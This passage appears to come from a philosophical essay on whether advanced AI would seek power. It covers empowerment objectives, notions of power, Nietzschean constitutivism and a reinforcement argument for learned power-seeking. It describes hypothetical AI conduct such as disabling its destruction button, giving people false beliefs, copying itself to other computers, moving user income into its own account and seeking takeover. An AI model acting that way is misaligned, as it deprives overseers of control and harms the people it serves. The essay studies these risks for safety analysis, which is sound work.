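| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

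These figures count any loss, however small, so they do not show how badly the bystanders fared. But assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the user was near. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment-maximising ones expected the bystander to move at random and so had less reason to stop it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did not benefit the user.

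Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective for whole populations. They replace channel capacity with a measure of how well a person could attain each of many possible goals. In its simplest form, this measure is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared chances of success. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain still has 3 bits. With the two buttons that misfire 10% of the time, the person has log₂(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits, ignoring a discount for delay.

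This measure also accounts for human error. An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible, but Heitzig and Potham's AI would offer fewer, because people choose badly when they have very many options. When it combines different people's scores, it gives most weight to those with the least power. At one setting, if four people each start with 1 bit of power, no gain to three of them could make up for the fourth losing theirs.

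The AI would maximise this total "softly", favouring actions with higher scores without always taking the highest. Heitzig and Potham recommend this because the measure will probably miss something important about power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they suggest that such an objective might be safer than maximising a utility function directly.

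An AI that wanted only to empower people could still seek power for itself as a means to that end. In a simple model, Heitzig and Potham find that their AI would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. They also expect it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. It might also gain more power than it gave away, for example if it did research and only it could understand some of the results.

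## Where the notions of power predict different conduct

People who worry that AI will seek power usually imagine it taking control of money, factories, armies or governments. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that "power" has at least three meanings in this debate. They think an AI with goals would very probably seek power in one of these senses, but it is much less clear that the AI would seek the kind that threatens people.

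### Three notions of power and a fourth

Resource control is the ability to allocate, withhold and otherwise direct things that matter to humanity. These include oxygen, money, and other people's decisions and movements, so the president of the United States has a great deal of resource control. Control of one of Jupiter's moons does not count, even if an AI needed that moon for its goal, because people's fate does not depend on the moon as it does on the Earth's iron. An agent can have resource control without using it. Levinstein and Rushing say that someone who could become king of the world but declines is still powerful, though less so than an actual king.

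An agent has goal-robust power when it is well placed to reach one particular goal, whatever happens along the way. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money gives that traveller power because it allows a change of plan. How much something helps depends on the goal and on the agent's abilities. Money does little for someone who wants to be a monk, and a car does little for someone who can't drive.

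An agent has goal-agnostic power when it is well placed to reach many possible goals. This notion of power depends on what an observer knows. Even if we have no idea what an agent wants, we can call it powerful if we think it would probably get what it wants. POWER, which Turner and colleagues defined as an average over many goals, measures this kind of power. Levinstein and Rushing think it is useful for forecasting, but they point out that the AI itself does not care what an observer would guess about its goals.

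The presidency gives a person control over enormous resources but helps with only some goals, and it would get in the way of others, such as a career in professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would turn down the presidency.

Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI to seek goal-robust power, at least for distant goals, but they do not think we can infer from this whether it would seek resource control. An AI that wanted a hundred thousand Twitter followers could become famous, pay people to follow it, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force people to follow it. The best plan would depend on its abilities and starting resources. It might also want people around to trade with. But if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or needed a great deal of some material that they also needed, a takeover could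 be among its best plans. Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at about 25%.

One of their examples is less reassuring than they intend. They imagine an AI that calculates π and decides its most robust plan is to spread hardy, π-calculating microbes through the galaxy instead of turning everything into computers. The AI might not need to control chip factories for this plan, but people could still lose a great deal to the microbes.

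The claim that power is a constitutive aim of action uses a fourth notion of power, the overcoming of resistance. Leffler illustrates it with someone who learns to play the guitar. The learner gains power over the activity by mastering it, without gaining control of anyone or any scarce resource.

This fourth kind of power is something an agent does, whereas the other three describe how well placed it is. Ivan Soll objects that power in the ordinary sense is a capacity, which a person can have without using it. Krch (2014), in *Nietzsche's Account of Human Excellence*, replies that Nietzsche deliberately departed from the ordinary sense because he denied that there is a doer behind the deed who is free to hold strength back. On this view strength is strong activity, just as lightning is only the flash, even though we speak of lightning as a separate thing that flashes.

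Krch may be right about Nietzsche, but the reply makes Nietzsche's notion of power even less like the formal measures. An idle agent with eight working buttons has 3 bits of empowerment, but it has no power if power is only the activity of overcoming resistance.

### One decision with four options

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a mountain hut. It can take a flat road or a steep path, detour to a depot for fuel and tools, or switch itself off. The steep path is slower and harder, but the robot can recharge at the hut, so it ends up in the same condition by either route. From the hut it can go on to two other places. With the supplies from the depot it can go on to eight. Once it is off, it can only stay off.

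If the rewards of the further states are random, as in the earlier example of POWER, and the robot's moves always work, the figures for where each option leads are:

| Option | Further states | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat road | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Steep path | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Depot | 8 | 8/9 | 3 bits |
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |

Both measures favour the depot and put shutdown last. They do not distinguish between the road and the path, because they depend only on where the robot ends up. A robot that only wants to deliver the parcel quickly takes the road, but one that aims at resistance has a reason to take the steep path. Its other aims could outweigh that reason.

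Suppose the steep path is also risky, and one time in five the robot falls into a gully where it can only stay put. The path's expected POWER is then 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 0.63, and its expected empowerment is 0.8 bits. Both are now lower than for the road. But a robot that aims at resistance might still prefer the path, since the chance of failure is often part of what makes a task hard.

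Whether a robot that wants goal-robust power goes to the depot depends on the weather. Suppose a delivery is worth 1, the delay from the detour subtracts 0.1, and the supplies raise the chance of success to 99%. Going to the depot first is then worth 0.99 − 0.1, or 0.89. The robot should therefore skip the depot on a fine day, when it has a 95% chance of getting through by road, but go there first in a storm, when the chance is only 60%.

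The depot is less attractive to a robot that aims at resistance, because fuel and tools make later journeys easier. The robot might still go there if the supplies let it attempt something much harder, as a mountaineer buys oxygen for a peak they couldn't climb without it.

All of these robots have some reason to avoid shutdown, including the one that aims at resistance, since it will meet none once it is off. But an aim present in every action does not by itself give an agent a reason to keep acting, just as a chess player can aim at checkmate in every game without wanting to play another. The reason to keep acting would have to come from a drive.

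### A helicopter and a choice of opponents

A pilot offers to fly a climber to the summit by helicopter. A climber who only wants the view should accept, but one who wants to climb the mountain will refuse, even though flying would be faster and safer.

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought this attitude was characteristic of games. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he says that players adopt rules requiring them to use "worse rather than better means for reaching an end". Golfers, for instance, could carry the ball to the hole instead of hitting it with a club. In everything else people do, he says, adding unnecessary obstacles would be strange. If he is right, the climber's refusal is good evidence that people sometimes seek resistance, but weak evidence that they seek it in every action.

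Katsafanas can answer that people want only the resistance that fits their activity. Flying in a helicopter isn't climbing, so a climber has to refuse the ride, but a rescuer trying to reach an injured person is doing something else and can accept it. This is plausible, but we then have to know which activity an agent is engaged in before we can predict what it will do. An AI that could either look up a proof or work it out might do either, depending on whether its activity was answering questions or solving problems.

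If the helicopter stays at the summit, the passenger can go on to more places than the climber can. The flight would then rank higher on both POWER and empowerment. The climber might still like to own a helicopter but not fly it, because people can want a capacity without wanting to use it.

The choice of a chess opponent separates wanting to win from wanting resistance. Suppose a player has a 95% chance of beating a beginner, a 50% chance of beating an equal and a 2% chance of beating a master. If the player only wants to win, the beginner is the best choice. A player who aims at resistance wants an opponent who is hard to beat but not impossible. One rough way to score this is to multiply the chance of losing, which stands for the resistance, by the chance of winning, which stands for overcoming it:

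- beginner: 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05
- equal: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- master: 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02

An equally skilled opponent has the highest score. If only beginners are available, a chess player can make the game harder by starting without a queen. An AI that wanted resistance might similarly give up money or computing power to make a task harder, which would be strange if it wanted to control resources.

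Once the game starts, however, the two players may behave much the same. To overcome resistance, a player has to try to win, and Levinstein and Rushing use control of the centre of the board as an example of goal-robust power. A player who loves a hard game will try to take the centre just as eagerly as one who only wants the prize. An aim at resistance is therefore likely to affect which tasks an agent chooses more than how it carries them out.

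### An agent with no rivals left

If an AI has defeated every rival and nothing can resist it, it could hardly be more powerful in terms of resource control. If it wants paperclips, it can make them. If it wants only empowerment, it may stop, like the agent in the maze when no neighbouring square offers more empowerment. If it aims at overcoming resistance, it has none left to overcome.

Such an AI might stop acting. If it aims at resistance only when it acts, stopping is not a failure. But if it has the kind of drives Katsafanas describes, it will look for something else to do. It could turn to mathematics or distant planets, and if it runs out of hard problems, it could make itself less capable or play against a copy of itself.

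It might also have spared its last rival. Suppose a final victory is worth 10 to the AI, but it will never meet resistance again afterwards. If it lets the rival recover each time, it gets a contest worth 4 every year, starting now. With a yearly discount factor of γ, the contests are worth 4 + 4γ + 4γ² + …, or 4/(1 − γ), in total. This is more than 10 if γ is greater than 0.6, so the AI would spare the rival unless it were very impatient. It would also have less reason to spare the rival if there were many other obstacles to overcome.

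Miyasaki (2013), in *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology*, sees a contradiction in Reginster's reading of Nietzsche, from which Katsafanas takes his notion of power. If an agent wants to have overcome its obstacles, resistance is only a means, and the agent has no reason to look for more of it once it has won. If the agent instead wants the activity of overcoming, each success ends what it wants to continue, so it would want both to preserve the resistance and to get rid of it.

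This is less of a problem when there are many obstacles. A reader of detective stories wants to find out who committed the murder and also wants another story afterwards. These wishes conflict only when the reader reaches the last story, or when the AI reaches its last rival. Miyasaki's objection therefore does not refute the theory, but it shows that "encountering and overcoming resistance" does not determine what the AI would do when it has only one rival left.

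Sparing the rival may not be enough, either. If the AI could crush it at any moment, the AI has to hold back to keep the contest going, like a parent who lets a child win at draughts. A real contest would require a strong rival. Miyasaki (2014), in *A Nietzschean Case for Illiberal Egalitarianism*, similarly argues that people get the feeling of power from resistance proportionate to their own strength, so inequality deprives even the advantaged of worthy opponents. Miyasaki adds that a balance of powers prevents domination and exploitation.

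An AI that reasoned this way might help its rivals become stronger and give up some of its own advantages. But its rivals need not be human, and if other AI systems were better opponents, this reasoning would not lead it to keep people strong.

### Conflicting readings of Nietzsche

Some of what Nietzsche wrote sounds much more like the power that people fear. In section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he describes life as essentially appropriation, injury and the overpowering of what is foreign and weaker. This does not fit easily with a love of resistance, because the weak usually resist less. In a note that Krch quotes, he says that whatever is overwhelmed has in the end "entirely gone over into the power domain of the aggressor". In another note, he says that living things do not want to preserve themselves, and that "everything is to be added and accumulated".

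Krch nevertheless argues that by power Nietzsche always means overcoming resistance, even when he writes of mastery. One of Nietzsche's examples is a person seeking knowledge, who masters new experiences by fitting them into familiar categories, which harms nobody. But an agent could also overcome resistance by absorbing whatever resists it, as the notes about appropriation suggest. It would then accumulate things as it went, and the two readings would predict similar conduct.

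In a passage from *On the Genealogy of Morals* quoted on the podcast Will to Joy, Nietzsche writes that "every animal abhors troublemakers and obstacles of every kind" that stand between it and the best conditions for venting its power. This seems to contradict the idea that living things seek resistance, but these obstacles are on the way to those conditions. A boxer may hate the traffic on the way to a fight and still want a strong opponent. The passage does suggest that Nietzsche's animals would gladly do without much of the resistance they meet.

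Siemens finds two attitudes to resistance in Nietzsche's late writings. In the first, resistance is a stimulant, and Nietzsche gives the example of tickling, in which a series of small hindrances adds up to pleasure. A strong creature seeks resistance and gains power from overcoming it, while an exhausted one feels overwhelmed and loses strength. On this view, whether an agent seeks resistance depends on its condition, so an exhausted robot should avoid the steep path.

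According to Siemens, Nietzsche separates active power from resistance altogether in other notes. Something has to hold a lump of matter together before it can push anything, and Nietzsche credits this to forces that order and connect, which Siemens describes as non-coercive. Siemens also finds Nietzsche praising the strength to remain calm and not react to every stimulus. An AI that was powerful in this sense might not be interested in beating its rivals, and might not mind if it had no rivals.

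This kind of will to power would be much gentler, though not necessarily harmless. Nietzsche also describes the process that holds things together as a way of increasing power, by drawing more and more into one mass. An AI that organised everything around itself could gain control of a great deal without ever seeking conflict.

Miyasaki goes further than Siemens and denies that the will to power is a desire or drive. On this interpretation, the will to power describes all events, and it tends toward "the activity of resistance as such" rather than toward accumulating power or overcoming resistance. Every action affects something that offers some resistance, so every action achieves what the will to power tends toward. Miyasaki accepts that the claim is in a sense a tautology, and says that Nietzsche used it to reject false explanations of events, not to provide a new one.

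If Miyasaki is right, Nietzsche's will to power cannot help to predict what an AI will choose, because the robot would realise it equally on the road, on the steep path and on the way to the depot. Katsafanas's version is more useful for prediction, since the robot could achieve its aim more fully on the steep path, but it requires showing that agents really have this aim.

In *The Equivocal Use of Power in Nietzsche's Failed Anti-Egalitarianism*, Miyasaki (2013) distinguishes power as superiority over others from power as a feeling, and argues that Nietzsche's case against equality shifts from one to the other. People who predict how AI will behave can make the same mistake by treating evidence that agents enjoy a challenge as evidence that they want to be superior to everyone else.

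### When seeking resistance would lead to control over people

An agent that aims at resistance could still end up controlling people, most obviously if the resistance comes from them. On Katsafanas's account, the agent always meets resistance in pursuing some other end, so whether it seeks to control people depends largely on that end. An AI that wanted to win elections or wars would have to overcome human opponents, and it might prefer the ones who fought back hardest. An AI that wanted to prove theorems could find the resistance it sought in difficult mathematical problems, without having to overcome anyone.

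Even the theorem-prover might need a lot of resources. Reginster thinks success leads to a search for greater resistance, and harder problems often take more resources to solve. An AI that had run out of theorems it could prove with a thousand computers might want a million. It would then have the ordinary instrumental reason to acquire them, and if people needed the same computers or electricity, its pursuit of difficulty would bring it into conflict with them.

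People could also get in an AI's way by making things too easy. The AI might try to stop them from solving a problem before it did, or from switching it off halfway through. If it valued people as opponents, it might also prevent them from surrendering or leaving, much as gamekeepers protect pheasants so that there will be something to shoot. People kept for a contest would be alive, and perhaps well equipped, but the AI would have a great deal of control over their lives.

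None of this would follow if the AI could find enough resistance elsewhere. A copy of itself would always be an equal opponent, and it could make almost any task harder by giving up some of its advantages. Taking over the world might also be a poor challenge for an AI far more capable than people, so it might have little interest in a takeover for its own sake. It could still attempt one if it needed the world's computers for something harder.

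## Whether artificial systems would have the constitutive aim

An AI would behave in these ways only if it aimed at resistance in the first place. The argument that it would is short:

1. Every action aims at power, and behaviour without this aim is not action.
2. Capable AI systems act.
3. So capable AI systems aim at power.

The conclusion follows only if "act" means the same thing throughout. People who say that AI systems act usually mean that the systems send emails, delete files and rent servers, whereas Katsafanas also requires reflective choice.

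In *Normativity and the Will to Power*, Huddleston starts from cases that most people would agree about. Cats and dogs act, while plants turning toward the sun and massage chairs do not. He treats complex computers as a borderline case, along with companies and people absent-mindedly twirling a pencil. His own simple account of action requires only that a goal guide the agent. Many AI agents would probably meet that requirement, but this would not show that they aimed at power.

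Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives. If they are right, the argument does not yet apply to any AI system. But their description fits some systems better than others. ROME, for example, mined cryptocurrency although nobody had programmed it to.

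Katsafanas derives the aim at power from drives, and Leffler stresses that only actions that come from drives would have this aim. So even an AI that acts would aim at power only if it had drives, which lead to a search for new objects after each success, and not just goals.

### Four systems

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off again when it is warm. It never finishes this job, but that doesn't mean it has a drive to heat rooms. A device with that drive would look for cold rooms, and might open a window to cool a warm one so that it could heat it again. The thermostat works just as well on a mild day when the heating stays off.

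Many AI systems will have standing goals, such as keeping a website running. Such a system could work continuously for years and still have no drive, because its goal would be best served if nothing ever went wrong.

A chess engine searches for the moves most likely to win, but it does not look for stronger opponents. If its opponent leaves a queen undefended, the engine takes it, while a person who had hoped for a hard game might be disappointed. When the game ends, the engine does nothing until somebody starts another. Some engines learned chess by playing millions of games against themselves, so they always had an equal opponent. The programmers chose this training, though someone who sought resistance would have chosen it too.

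Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to repair a faulty program. It reads the code, makes a change, runs the tests, fails, tries something else, succeeds, reports this and stops. An agent with a drive to repair programs would go looking for another fault. The language-model agent has overcome some resistance, perhaps a good deal, but it would have stopped sooner if its first change had worked, and it would probably have used a ready-made repair if it had found one.

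The operator could put the agent in a loop that gives it a new program to repair whenever it finishes one. The work would then never end, but the agent would not be seeking it. Katsafanas might say that each repair is part of a larger action, as a pen stroke is part of writing a paper. But the larger project here belongs to the user, and the agent may not know what the program is for.

A reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards, comes closer to having a drive if it is rewarded for novelty. Engineers sometimes use such rewards to make a learner explore. For example, they might set the reward for the *n*th visit to a place at 1/√*n*, so that the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. As a place becomes familiar, visiting it earns less, and the learner moves on. Each place is a temporary object of the learner's continuing exploration, much as each painting is a temporary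 object of a person's creative drive.

But a place can be new without being hard to reach. If one unvisited room is behind an open door and another is behind a locked one, entering either earns the same reward, so a learner that prefers earlier rewards will go through the open door first.

The engineers might instead reward the learner whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. A television showing random static would then provide rewards forever, and the learner might never leave it. The learner would have a lasting preference for surprise but would make little effort, like the viewer on the couch in Katsafanas's example. Even if the static's unpredictability counts as resistance, the learner never overcomes it, and its rewards would end if it did.

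Engineers could also reward difficulty directly, by giving the most reward for tasks at which the learner succeeds about half the time. This might well produce a system that seeks resistance. If they then removed that part of the reward and retrained the system, it would still pursue goals. So a machine can have the aim that Katsafanas describes, but it seems able to lose that aim and still act.

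Of these four systems, the language-model agent comes closest to reflective choice, since it can compare plans and give reasons for preferring one. The novelty learner comes closest to having a drive, but it may be unable to reflect at all. Katsafanas's argument requires both reflection and drives, which occur together in humans, but engineers can apparently build systems that have one without the other.

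### Enoch's shmagent

A constitutivist could reply that systems without the aim are not really acting. David Enoch's best-known objection to constitutivism, published in 2006, imagines a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without the aim that is supposed to be constitutive of agency. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes the shmagent's speech, which begins "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like". The shmagent accepts that it is not an agent and asks why it should want to be one.

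Robertson explains the objection with a chess game between Ann and Bob. Ann moves her knight diagonally, and Bob tells her this is not chess. Ann replies that he can call it "schmess" if he likes, but this is how she is playing. The rules of chess give her a reason to move the knight properly only if she has some reason to play chess.

In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch says that norms constitutive of action may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. They could still matter to someone with an independent reason to be an agent, but constitutivism would not have explained that reason.

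Constitutivists usually answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Ferrero gives two reasons. First, every other activity falls within agency. Someone who plays chess is acting, and so is someone who pretends to play or decides to stop. Second, people cannot step outside agency to judge whether it is worthwhile. A chess player can stop playing and think about whether chess is a waste of time, but a person who thinks about whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Velleman had made much the same point. Even someone considering suicide is still deciding what to do.

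A shmagent that asks for a reason to be an agent is therefore already an agent. There could be real shmagents that never ask, but Ferrero thinks they pose no philosophical challenge. If one uttered Enoch's speech, it would be like a parrot taught to recite it.

Katsafanas's related reply depends on a low standard for action. He says that anyone who decides to perform a "shmaction" has already acted by deciding, and so already has the constitutive aim. Robertson is not sure that decisions are actions. Even if they are, a decision might have the aim while the behaviour that follows lacks it. People may also live by the values they grew up with without ever making a reflective decision about them.

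I think Ferrero's reply is a good one against a shmagent that wants to argue. It shows that nobody can demand a reason from outside the practice of giving reasons. But this is a point about who can take part in an argument, and a forecast about AI must also cover machines that don't argue.

### What developers could build

Ferrero accepts that agency is "ontologically optional", meaning that things can exist that are not agents and are indifferent to the standards of agency. Human agency lapses when people fall asleep or lose consciousness, and ends when they die. Agency is inescapable for those who are already deliberating, but this does not prevent a company from building a system that is not an agent.

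Suppose a company builds two systems that are equally good at planning, programming and negotiating, but only one aims at overcoming resistance. If Katsafanas is right about action, the other system never acts. The company can still sell it, and the system can still do anything its abilities allow. If its goal is to make money and the easiest way is to empty people's bank accounts, it may do so, and the victims would lose their savings whether or not this counts as an action.

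A shmagent, which resembles an agent but lacks the constitutive aim, could also seek resources, because Bostrom's argument requires only that a system has a goal and chooses what serves it. If a constitutivist doesn't count such systems as agents, the theory does not apply to them, but the systems are no safer.

Ferrero describes a person playing chess at gunpoint. She makes strong moves but has no interest in winning, so in Ferrero's view she is only pretending to play. She might still checkmate her opponent. Someone who doubts that a chess engine really aims at anything could say the same of it, but the engine would still be likely to win.

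An aim can also be inescapable for everyone who has it and still depend on how they came to be. In *Normativity and the Will to Power*, Huddleston imagines economists who spray a potion into the atmosphere that leaves anyone who breathes it in unable to strive for anything except maximising the satisfaction of their own preferences. Huddleston doubts that this would give people overriding reasons to maximise their satisfaction. But anyone trying to predict their behaviour would need to know about the potion and whether it had reached everybody. Training could similarly give one AI an inescapable aim that another AI never acquires.

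Ferrero's article offers a reply to all this, although it is about imaginary beings rather than machines. Enoch's shmagent is supposed to be just like an agent but without the constitutive aim, and Ferrero thinks Enoch has not explained how that could be. Ferrero also doubts that shmagents would behave much like agents. Their behaviour might match for a while, but it would match for long only in extraordinary circumstances.

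This complaint is fair when the being is merely imagined, but AI developers can explain why their systems resemble human agents. They train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward them for completing tasks that people do. The resemblance doesn't settle whether these systems also share the aims behind human behaviour, since a chess engine finds many of the moves a grandmaster would find without needing a grandmaster's love of chess.

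A constitutivist could argue that the similarity will disappear on hard tasks. Perhaps only a system that welcomes resistance would persist with a project that took months and met repeated setbacks. If so, developers who wanted very capable systems would have to build agents in the full sense, whether or not they meant to.

This could turn out to be true, which makes it more interesting than a dispute about the word "agent". But an ordinary goal can also make a system persist. A builder who badly wants to finish a bridge has reason to deal with floods, strikes and missing steel, even without welcoming them. Similarly, the goal of passing the tests is enough to explain why the language-model agent tried a second repair after the first had failed.

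Another difficulty comes from Ferrero's distinction between the general concept of agency and particular theories of it. In the general sense, agents can shape their conduct in response to reasons, and can give and ask for reasons. Velleman and Katsafanas offer competing theories of what this involves. Ferrero argues that agency is inescapable in the general sense and deliberately takes no side between the theories.

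A capable AI might be an agent in this general sense and show no sign of aiming at power. A defender of Katsafanas could insist that such an AI is not an agent, but it would be at least as natural to conclude that his theory of agency is wrong. The defender cannot use the general sense to establish that AI systems are agents and then switch to Katsafanas's theory to conclude that they seek power.

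### How strong the aim would have to be

Katsafanas sets a low standard for having the aim so that every action will meet it. Robertson notes that any intentional activity is enough. By this standard, an AI that corrects spelling meets resistance in misspelled words and overcomes it by correcting them. If AI systems act, they probably have the aim in this weak sense, but so does someone watching television on the couch, and we don't expect that person to seize power.

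An aim that could support a forecast would have to change what a system does. Suppose that a system gives each plan a score of

*v* + *wr*

where *v* is how well the plan serves the system's other goals, *r* is how much resistance it offers, and *w* is the strength of the aim at resistance. The system has to produce some software. It can adapt an existing program, with *v* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, or write a new one from scratch, with *v* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8. Adapting scores 1 + 0.1*w*, and starting from scratch scores 0.9 + 0.8*w*. The system chooses the harder plan only if *w* is greater than 1/7, or about 0.14.

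A constitutive aim requires only that *w* be greater than zero. If *w* were 0.01, the system would start from scratch only if doing so were less than 0.007 worse in other respects. The system would still have the aim, but an observer would hardly ever see any effect of it.

The aim might have even less effect than that. Silk distinguishes aiming at some particular degree of a thing from aiming at the thing itself, where more of it is better. A horror film, for example, aims to be scary, and the scarier the better. But if an agent aims only to meet some resistance, however little, both software plans satisfy the aim equally. The aim would not lead the agent to choose the harder plan even if the two were otherwise equally good.

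If *w* were 1, the system would keep refusing easy solutions, and its users would complain. The chess engine and the language-model agent do not behave like this, so probably not every capable system has so strong an aim. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove the aim, since customers pay for working software and do not care how hard it was to write. If developers can reduce *w* by changing the training, then the strength of the aim depends on training, and so does any forecast based on that strength, even if agency somehow guarantees that *w* never reaches zero.

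So the constitutivist faces a dilemma. Every AI that acts may well have a weak aim, but that gives us no reason to expect a takeover, or even a preference for harder work. A strong aim would support some predictions, but there is little reason to think that all capable systems have it.

### More power on reflection

The constitutivist's best answer is that the aim comes in degrees and that reflection strengthens its influence. On Katsafanas's account, agents who fully understand their motives can approve of their actions only if they also approve of will to power. Once they approve of this aim, he thinks, they cannot consistently ask why they should fulfil it. Since it can be fulfilled to different degrees, they are committed to fulfilling it more fully over the long run.

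On this view, a chess engine is no counterexample, because it does not reflect on its motives. The language-model agent may not reflect enough to be one either. But as AI systems became better at examining themselves, they would take on increasingly demanding projects. Unlike the claim about the couch, this is a real prediction, and it would be most worrying for the most advanced systems.

The argument that AI will seek power has several gaps. One is that the theory does not explain why agents should seek a lot of power rather than a little, as Robertson objects. Silk similarly notes that a person can reasonably want to make money without wanting to make as much as possible.

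Silk also doubts that agents who aim to approve of their motives thereby aim to approve of will to power. Suppose someone aims to help the neediest person in the world, who happens to be Bert, their worst enemy. It would be odd to say that they aim to help Bert, particularly if they deplore showing mercy to enemies. Similarly, an AI might aim to approve of whatever moves it, discover that this includes will to power, and be dismayed.

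A forecast requires that reflective agents actually come to favour greater power, not just that they ought to. Robertson considers this possibility by imagining a woman called Christine, who values compassion, equality, peacefulness and the absence of suffering. At least some of these values conflict with will to power, and on the descriptive version of the claim she would give those up if she exercised her agency fully. Yet Katsafanas says that such values still predominate in our culture. Human beings are the most reflective agents we know much about, and most of them have not made this change. Katsafanas can reply that they have not understood their motives well enough, but an AI might not either.

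The prediction could in principle be tested. Researchers would need systems that had never been rewarded for choosing difficult tasks, and would have to let each system choose its own projects over a long period, since an agent that gets all its work from users reveals little about what it would choose. They could then give some of the systems accurate information about their own motives and time to think about it. If Katsafanas is right, the informed systems should shift toward harder projects than the other systems do, even when easier projects would serve their other goals just as well.

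A positive result in language models would be hard to interpret, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people who love a challenge. A model might learn this preference from them and express it more freely when asked to reflect. To rule this out, the researchers would need to find the same change in systems trained very differently, including some that had learned nothing from people. They would also have to decide beforehand how much reflection is enough. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any system that kept choosing easy projects by saying it had not yet reflected enough.

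## Learned and selected desires for power, and what tests of models show

An AI could want power for its own sake even if agency does not require this desire. Training might produce it, or it might spread because AI systems that have it outlast those that do not.

### How reinforcement could produce a taste for power

When a developer rewards an AI's behaviour, training strengthens whatever in its network led to that behaviour. This is reinforcement. Since 2024, researchers who study how to make AI systems do what people intend have discussed an argument with six premises:

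1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own.
2. Doing this will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce the AI's power-seeking again and again.
6. The parts of the network that training strengthens will probably favour gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

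The AI will therefore probably seek power for itself when it can. On a more cautious version of the argument, there is only a decent chance that it will.

Power here means things like money, computing resources and access to other systems. The premise that many tasks involve seeking power is plausible, since an AI that runs an online shop has to earn money and one that trains other models has to get processors.

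A calculation shows how reinforcement could spread the behaviour. Suppose an AI reserves spare computers in 20 of its 100 attempts at a task, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 60% of the others. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its success, the AI will reserve spare computers in 25% of attempts in the next round and in about 82% after ten rounds. The behaviour spreads even if the spare computers are only correlated with the extra successes.

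Real training is more complicated than this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to check how much of a rise in power-seeking came from rewards.

But these figures measure only what the AI does. They would be the same if the AI reserved computers only because it expected to need them, so the argument depends on its last premise, that training will also produce a desire for power.

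There is some evidence that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its original purpose. The agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But a desire for keys is narrow, and an AI might similarly acquire separate desires for processors, passwords and cash. A general desire for power is more likely if the AI trains on thousands of tasks that have little in common except that power is useful in them.

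In a mild form, such a taste would mostly be a nuisance. The AI might rent a few more machines than it needed, bargain so hard that it lost future business, or move a little of the user's income into an account of its own. The bill for the DN42 scan is consistent with this, but also with a simple misjudgement. In a stronger form, the AI might copy itself to other computers and explain, perhaps sincerely, that it was protecting its ability to serve the user. Even if it cared about people and had no plan to take over anything, it could still acquire a great deal of power just in case it was needed.

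The argument comes with two predictions about AI agents built within about three years. These agents should be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals, and they should seek power in situations unlike those they were trained in, without this being part of any larger plan to gain power.

### Whether this is only an instrumental drive

Critics object that the argument describes ordinary instrumental convergence. An agent that must handle every kind of task will learn to keep some savings and a little spare computing power, for the same reason that people buy insurance and programmers add checks to their code. It may not know which emergency it is preparing for. Both predictions would then hold for agents that wanted power only as a means.

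The critics add that every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. Someone walking to a shop does not decide to contract each muscle, but the contractions still serve the purpose of buying milk. So even if some part of an AI's network pushes it toward power automatically, the AI as a whole may be using power as a means to other ends.

The reply is that the desire is supposed to belong to the whole agent. The strengthened parts of the network incline the agent toward power even when none of the agent's plans requires it, but these parts are not themselves agents with plans.

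There is a difference here that the two predictions don't show. Suppose renting a spare server costs $10 and would save $300 if the main one failed. If the chance of failure is 5%, the spare is worth $15 on average, and a sensible agent should rent it. If the chance is 1%, it is worth $3, and an agent that wants servers only as a means should decline. If an agent knows the chance is 1% and still rents the server, the comparison with insurance does not explain its choice.

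An AI that keeps acquiring servers might desire them, or it might only have a habit of acquiring them. Someone who has just moved house may likewise drive to the old address after work without wanting to go there. Such a habit should fade once the AI notices that it is wasting money. If the AI desires servers, it would still have some reason to continue and might find a new excuse.

If training produces a desire for power, developers may find it hard to remove. An AI that takes power for itself and one that takes it temporarily to finish the user's job may behave the same way during training, in which case rewarding good results or good methods would strengthen both motives. Developers would need feedback that distinguishes the two motives, perhaps based on activity inside the network.

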